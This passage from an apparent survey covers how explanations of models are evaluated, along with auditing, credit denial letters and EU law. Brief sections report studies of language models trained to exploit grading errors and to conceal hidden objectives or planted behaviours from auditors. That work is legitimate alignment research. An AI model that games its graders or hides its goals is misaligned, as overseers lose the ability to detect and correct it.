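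A low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the latent has no simple meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* raises this problem and scores latents without writing any explanation. That helps researchers compare autoencoders, but not check whether a particular explanation is right.

### Could the simulator succeed without the explanation?

A capable simulator might predict well because it can do the task itself, or because the test contains clues. A high score would then be weak evidence of the explanation's quality. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that several public tests contain such clues.

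Neuronpedia, a website that stores explanations of latents, cuts each example passage so that the most active word is nearly always in the middle. Fuzzing therefore marks the middle word when the latent is active, but rarely when it isn't. Chen tried a rule that checks only whether the middle word is marked. For OpenAI's neurons, whose five most active passages are listed first, he tried a rule that predicts activity only on those five. Neither rule uses the explanation or the text.

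| Test | Rule that ignores the explanation | Language model with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 latents (balanced accuracy) | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Simulation, 400 OpenAI neurons (correlation) | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Simulation, 49 latents, passages cut at random (correlation) | 0.015 | 0.331 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last row uses passages that Chen cut at random points to remove the clue about position. The rule in that row is the best possible guess based on position alone.

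The exact figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Chen had to reconstruct the marks, which Neuronpedia doesn't store. If the marks on inactive examples were in random places, the rule would get 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and doesn't depend on their positions, got 0.969. Chen chose the rule for OpenAI's neurons after looking at the data, which makes it look somewhat better than it should.

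None of this shows that the language models used the clues. In the few examples where the middle-word clue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. A scorer can get a high score on such a test whether or not it used the explanation.

Chen proposes two controls, which are to report the best result that any rule can achieve without the explanation and to give the scorer an explanation for a different latent. On the randomly cut passages, swapping the explanation reduced the correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, and from 0.194 to 0.019 when the scorer was an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Both scorers were clearly using the explanations on these passages, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activity unexplained.

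### Predicting answers to changed questions

The usual simulation task for explanations of a model's answers, known as counterfactual simulatability, is to predict what the model will do when the question changes. Because the question has changed, an explanation can't do well just by repeating the original answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test with two phases. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. It then gets the same information plus the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) averages the results over several predictor models and reports the difference:

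simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The toy lender example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the lender uses its original formula again, with a limit of 5 points, and a predictor again has to guess the decision if the applicant corrects two of her four adverse factors. The predictor guesses correctly in all six possible cases with attribution A and in five with attribution B.

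But the lender would approve her in five of the six cases, so a predictor with no explanation could do as well as one with B by guessing "approve" every time. B provides no gain, and A provides a gain of 17 percentage points, which is the largest possible when guessing is already right in five of the six cases. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, so it helps to report the accuracy without the explanation as well.

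Subtraction doesn't remove every problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the predictor may ignore the explanation, which would hide the value of a good one. An explanation can also score too well. It might mention a medical fact that helps the predictor work out the correct diagnosis. If the model under study usually gives correct diagnoses, the predictor's accuracy will rise even if the model never used that fact. A sensible control is to substitute an explanation that another model wrote for the same answer. If the predictor does equally well, the original explanation was probably informative about the task rather than this model in particular.

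Explanations that help a machine may not help a person. Bills and colleagues worried that explanations might help a simulator in ways people couldn't understand, so they checked that people also preferred the high-scoring ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the two-phase test with both people and language models, a more direct check if the purpose is to help users.

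### A machine that takes the human test

The Machine Interpretability Score, an automated test that Zimmermann and colleagues built for units in image classifiers, agreed most closely with people. It doesn't need a language model. Like the human participants, the program picks which of two new images activates a unit more.

The program calculates how similar each new image is, on average, to the strongly activating examples and to the weakly activating ones. The difference between these two averages is Δ. If Δ₁ belongs to the new image that really does activate the unit more and Δ₂ to the other, then

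probability of the right choice = σ(α × (Δ₁ − Δ₂))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small amount of human data. If the strongly activating image has Δ₁ = 0.3 and the other has Δ₂ = −0.1, the difference is positive, so the probability is above one half. The score is the average over 20 such tests.

The unit's actual activity determines the right answer, as with a simulator, but other researchers had adjusted the program's measure of similarity to match human judgments. That is probably one reason the program does worse on the units that people find hard. A language model that predicts a neuron's activity has not been adjusted this way, so the strong agreement here is not evidence that simulators in general can replace human judges.

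Automation made much larger comparisons possible. An earlier study with people had cost at least $12,000 and compared only nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues compared hundreds, and found that more accurate image classifiers tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

### Asking a language model for its opinion

Asking a language model to rate an explanation's faithfulness takes far fewer resources. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* did this to compare methods for explaining why language models misread ambiguous words. The judge received the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and one explanation, then rated the explanation's faithfulness from 0 to 10. The average scores, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, were 0.71 for the paper's own method, 0.59 for a method that intervenes in the model's internal activity, and 0.25 for LIME.

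The judge had no access to the model's computation and made no checkable prediction. Its instructions told it to focus on whether the explanation identified the clue that should settle the word's meaning. An explanation that names the right clue will score well even if the model ignored that clue. The ranking may be correct, but the scores mainly show which explanations read like good accounts of the task. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges applies equally here, because a language model that reads only the text has no more information than a person would.

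Judging whether a text mentions a hint is a more limited use of a language model, since the text contains all the information required. The classifiers in Young's study still often disagreed, but researchers can settle such disagreements by defining more precisely what counts as a mention and checking a sample by hand. They can't learn what the model that wrote the text computed by rereading it.

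Suppose an edited model answers "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", and one explanation calls her a researcher while another calls her a lawyer. Both explanations fit the answer equally well, so a language model that judges them from this text alone can only guess which is faithful. A language model acting as a simulator can use each explanation to predict how the edited model will answer a new question, such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", and running the edited model once on that question will show which prediction was right.

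## Which evidence should oversight rely on?

Overseeing an AI system means being able to question its decisions and have it corrected or stopped. Explanations are one source of evidence for this, but overseers need them for different purposes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples. A regulator may want to know whether race or sex unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor wants to be sure a clinical model doesn't rely on features with no biological relevance. A developer may only want a list of the features a model uses, so she can drop the others. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all three purposes.

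Overseers also differ in what they can check for themselves.

| Overseer | What they must decide | What they can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a system or its operator breaks the law | Documents, and the model if the law gives access |
| Auditor | Whether the system meets a stated requirement | The model's outputs, sometimes its code and data |
| Developer | What to repair, and whether to release the system | Everything |
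| Person affected by a decision | Whether to look for an error, contest the decision or try again | Only the explanation |

An applicant with only a letter can't run the lender's model, so somebody else has to check that the letter is true. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly suggest that regulators, interested individuals or accredited inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could do this. They want auditors to understand the system, and they want its explanations to be faithful, stable and available for as many cases as possible. They also want the auditor to report trusting the system, which seems an odd requirement. They point out that the people harmed by a system usually play no part in audits, often because they don't know that it harmed them.

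### The case for formal scores

People accept plausible falsehoods, as the law students did when they trusted rules that hid a model's use of race and gender. This is especially dangerous when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, which Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call an adversarial context in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A bank that expects a refused applicant to use its explanation against it has no incentive to reveal how its model works. A formal score doesn't improve just because the bank's letter sounds reasonable, and a computer can calculate it for every letter. Jacovi and Goldberg come closest to this position, since they want to keep human judgments of quality out of any test of faithfulness.

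Haufe and colleagues agree that human judgment is not enough, but they think the existing faithfulness scores are also inadequate. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that has no relationship with the outcome but helps a model correct for distortion in another feature. Suppose a recruitment test gives people from one region 10 points fewer than equally able people from elsewhere. A good hiring model will add the 10 points back. Removing region from the model's input makes its predictions worse, so a removal test will confirm that region is important. An auditor could then conclude that the model considers people from that region more able, when it is only correcting a fault in the test.

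According to Haufe and colleagues, Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to suppressors, and removal-based scores are higher when they do. But the attribution in this example is faithful, because the model does use the region. The auditor mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about the applicants. To avoid this, she needs to know how region, test results and ability are related in the data, which she can't learn from a score based only on the model.

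### The case for results with users

Even a faithful explanation does not help oversight if the overseer cannot use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's preference for testing real users on real tasks fits this view. A lender would then have to show that its letters help applicants find errors in their files.

The main objection is that people can do well for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is true. For example, a heatmap that ignored the classifier helped people judge its labels about as well as Grad-CAM did. People can also do badly with a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which participants tended to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right, and they warn that experts may reject a correct explanation because it relies on a pattern they don't know.

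Somebody also has to decide which result counts. A lender could report that applicants found its letters satisfying and rarely complained, but this might only mean that the letters contained nothing applicants could challenge. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what users believe they understand and what they actually understand. Comparing the two would show whether a letter reassured applicants without informing them, but it requires questions with known answers.

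### The case for tasks with known answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither can show whether the patient is healthy. They want researchers to define an equally narrow task for each explanation method and then test whether the method helps with that task.

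For example, a developer might suspect that her image model detects tennis rackets by looking for people. She tests whether an explanation can reveal that a model relies on an object that usually appears alongside the target, because "debugging" would be too vague a task. Chen and colleagues treat reliance on objects that rarely appear with the target as a separate problem, because there are few pictures of both to detect it from. They also want developers to try simpler checks first. In one study they cite, telling people how confident the model was proved competitive with giving them explanations.

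Planting a flaw in a model tests both whether an explanation is accurate and whether people can use it. An explanation that misdescribes the model will lead people to the flaw only by luck, and one that nobody understands won't lead them there at all. The test is scored by whether people find the flaw, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right.

The results so far are mixed. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked people to assess image classifiers with deliberate defects. Participants failed to identify the defective models from heatmaps and relied mainly on the labels the models gave.

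In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that grade answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective using the model's internal activity, behaviour and training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but because the successful teams had several kinds of evidence, we can't tell how much the explanations of the model's internals contributed.

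*AuditBench* (2026) used 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. The auditor was another language model with various tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not make the auditor more successful, and the auditor did best with tools that only query the audited model. A tool's good result when tested alone is therefore weak evidence that it will help an auditor find more flaws, at least when the auditor is a language model.

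The main objection to this approach is that real flaws may not resemble planted ones. An auditor who finds every planted use of race might still miss a flaw that nobody thought to plant. Haufe and colleagues, who strongly support tests with known answers, accept that these tests can provide only partial validation and are best at showing that a method fails. The tests are still useful to a regulator, who can reject a method that misses the flaw she is worried about.

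### Faithfulness first, then utility?

These kinds of evidence are compatible. Stumpf and colleagues propose checking that an explanation is technically valid before testing it on users. This order saves money, because computation costs less than recruiting people, and it avoids testing how well people use a false explanation.

For the toy lender, however, the first step has no clear result. Rationale P = {delinquency, inquiries} does better on sufficiency loss and Q = {short history, delinquency} does better on comprehensiveness, so either could pass while the other fails. Haufe and colleagues start from a better place. They would ask the people concerned what they need to know and turn the answer into a formal requirement before designing and testing a method. The correct order is therefore to define the purpose, then test faithfulness, then test utility. If a letter exists to help applicants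 find errors, the faithfulness test should measure the effect of correcting an entry, and the user test should count the errors that applicants find.

This proposal works only if the purpose is specific enough to determine the test. American credit law is a good case for checking this because it has required explanations for half a century and specifies what they must contain.

### What must an American denial letter say?

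Lenders' duty to give reasons goes back to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* officially interprets the part about denial letters. It requires accurate reasons and rules out omissions. If the lender used a scoring system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded".

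The interpretation is less demanding about detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. The interpretation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. It doesn't require a particular method for selecting them either. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

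Comparing scores with averages works only if each factor has its own score. The simple scorecards that lenders have long used score each factor separately, but the toy lender has only a joint score of 4 points for a short history and high utilization.

Wells Fargo's researchers proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values to get the missing numbers. It compares the applicant with an approved customer, divides the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. If the approved customer has no adverse factors, the result is attribution A = (2, 2, 3, 2.5), so a letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

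| Entries corrected in the applicant's file | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 4 | 5.5 |
| High utilization | 4 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points, and the utilization entry is a mistake. Correcting it would get the applicant her loan. But the letter leads her to check two other entries, which are right, so the lender still refuses her. Improving only one of those entries would not have reversed the decision. The letter is more useful to an applicant who can improve both, since that would lower her score to 4.

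### Which choices does the law settle?

Shanklin and colleagues examine this procedure by considering what the letter explains, what the rules require, and what the letters are for. Lawmakers wanted the letters to make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they would have to state their reasons, and to show applicants where they had fallen short, so that they could improve or correct their records.

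All three considerations support a baseline near the passing mark. The letter explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. One of the averages the CFPB suggests is taken over applicants who only just passed. And an applicant learns more from being compared with the standard she missed than with an ideal customer.

Shanklin and colleagues think it is still an open question how to treat joint effects. Dividing the 4 points between history and utilization avoids counting them twice, which is a reasonable aim if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the total. But the rules don't specify that meaning, and the letter doesn't list any shares. Helping applicants correct errors is a reason to choose the factors whose correction would make the most difference.

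That alternative can fail too. Suppose the lender adds 8 points if an applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. If she has both, correcting just one has no effect. A letter based on single corrections would list delinquency and inquiries but omit the largest penalty in the file. A letter based on Shapley values would list both history and utilization, because each would be assigned 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't replace one rule with the other. They also leave for future work which model responses should count in a letter's favour and how to combine them.

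A lender can sometimes avoid the problem. The toy lender has only four factors, so it could name them all without exceeding four reasons, but a real lender may have dozens. The Wells Fargo procedure also lets lenders group related features into a single factor. If the toy lender grouped history with utilization, the pair would receive all 4 points and come first in the letter. This would help the applicant, but the lender's choice of groups can then determine the stated reasons as much as the formula does.

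In 2022 the CFPB stated that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons in these letters. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, though Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty itself remains. In April 2026 it published a new rule, which took effect in July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, this is the first time the agency has taken the position that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that harm a group without intent to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using statistical analyses of such effects under the Act. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the new rule probably makes a lender's stated reasons more important as evidence, although lenders who discriminate on purpose are the least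 likely to state their real reasons.

### What happens when the lender retrains its model?

The reasons can also change when the model is retrained, even if the applicant's data stays the same. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are typically strongly correlated in lending data. They write that if a lender trained such a model 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP could rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest, so a report that names income as the main reason is a "coin flip".

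This example is a warning, not a measurement of real letters. Its ranking averages over many cases, while a letter concerns one applicant. A change in order also matters only if it changes which factors the letter lists. If retraining changed the toy lender's formula from 3d + 2.5q to 2.5d + 3q, with the joint term unchanged, a letter with two reasons would still list delinquency and inquiries, but a letter with one reason would switch from delinquency to inquiries.

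Both letters can still be true after such a switch, because each describes the model that made the decision, but the switch makes them poor advice for someone who plans to reapply after the next update. Averaging the attributions of many retrained models would make the letter more stable, but only one of those models scored the applicant, and the letter has to describe what the lender actually considered. A lender could instead describe the model it used and warn that the order of the reasons may change.

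### What do European law and technical standards require?

Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, must make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part such a system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision.

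Neither provision names a metric for explanations, although the Act does require numbers for other things. Article 13, for example, requires a system's instructions to report its accuracy and how the supplier measured it. Bordt and colleagues read the draft Act's Article 13 as requiring transparency, but not necessarily explanations as computer scientists understand them.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley summarises. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in the Act's third chapter, including Article 13, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's main list. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists credit scoring as one of these uses.

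Article 86 is in a different chapter, so this postponement doesn't seem to cover it, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed chapter. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that suppliers must disclose under Article 13. That is possible, but the Article connects this phrase with a system's accuracy and risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone would have to show that unstable rankings affect accuracy or lead to one of these risks.

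Haufe and colleagues reviewed guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, a preliminary German standard on explainability, and two other frameworks. Technical standards usually contain the detail that laws leave out, but the review found these documents relatively abstract, with no concrete rules for particular uses. A lender that followed them would still have to choose its own score.

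### Who should choose the score?

A provider who chooses the score can often choose which explanation rates better. The toy lender can report sufficiency loss if it wants to send P, or comprehensiveness if it prefers Q. Choosing the baseline gives it even more freedom. The table shows Shapley values for the same applicant and formula against four different baselines, each a customer whom the lender would approve under a limit of 5 points.

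| Adverse factors of the approved customer | Customer's score | Shapley values (h, u, d, q) | Reasons in a two-reason letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Delinquency, inquiries |
| High utilization | 0 | (4, 0, 3, 2.5) | Short history, delinquency |
| Short history | 0 | (0, 4, 3, 2.5) | High utilization, delinquency |
| Short history and high utilization | 4 | (0, 0, 3, 2.5) | Delinquency, inquiries |

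Each letter follows from a correct calculation that satisfies Shapley's axioms. A lender wanting to avoid questions about its utilization data could pick any customer as the baseline except the one with only a short history. Choosing a baseline close to the passing mark doesn't solve this. The last customer is the closest to that mark, but she shares the applicant's short history and high utilization, so the comparison gives those factors no points.

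Bordt and colleagues show that providers of real models have similar freedom. Without breaking any rule, a provider can vary the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. The researchers found that four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model, and that every individual in a standard German credit dataset had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

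The choice of model is the hardest to police. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. A lender could therefore train several models of similar accuracy and use the one with the least embarrassing reasons. The reasons in its letters would be faithful to that model, so no faithfulness score would detect how the lender chose it.

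Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups on data she chooses. This is sound advice for finding discrimination. They also suggest that society could forbid opaque models where it is unwilling to give providers any discretion. They expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, though they know of no research on this. The toy lender gives some reason to doubt that expectation, because its one-line formula can still be used to justify three different letters.

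The claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model is too strong for denial letters. The applicant can't query the model and has only the letter to act on. An auditor therefore has to check the letters as well as the model, and should choose the baseline and the test before seeing which ones favour the lender.

If the purpose is to help people find errors, she could take a sample of refused applications, correct each adverse factor separately and rerun the model. She would flag every letter that leaves out a factor whose correction would have reversed the refusal. With a limit of 6 points, she would find in four runs that the toy lender's letter leaves out two such factors. Correcting one factor at a time would miss the 8-point penalty that either history or utilization can trigger, so she should also correct the factors in pairs, which takes six more runs.
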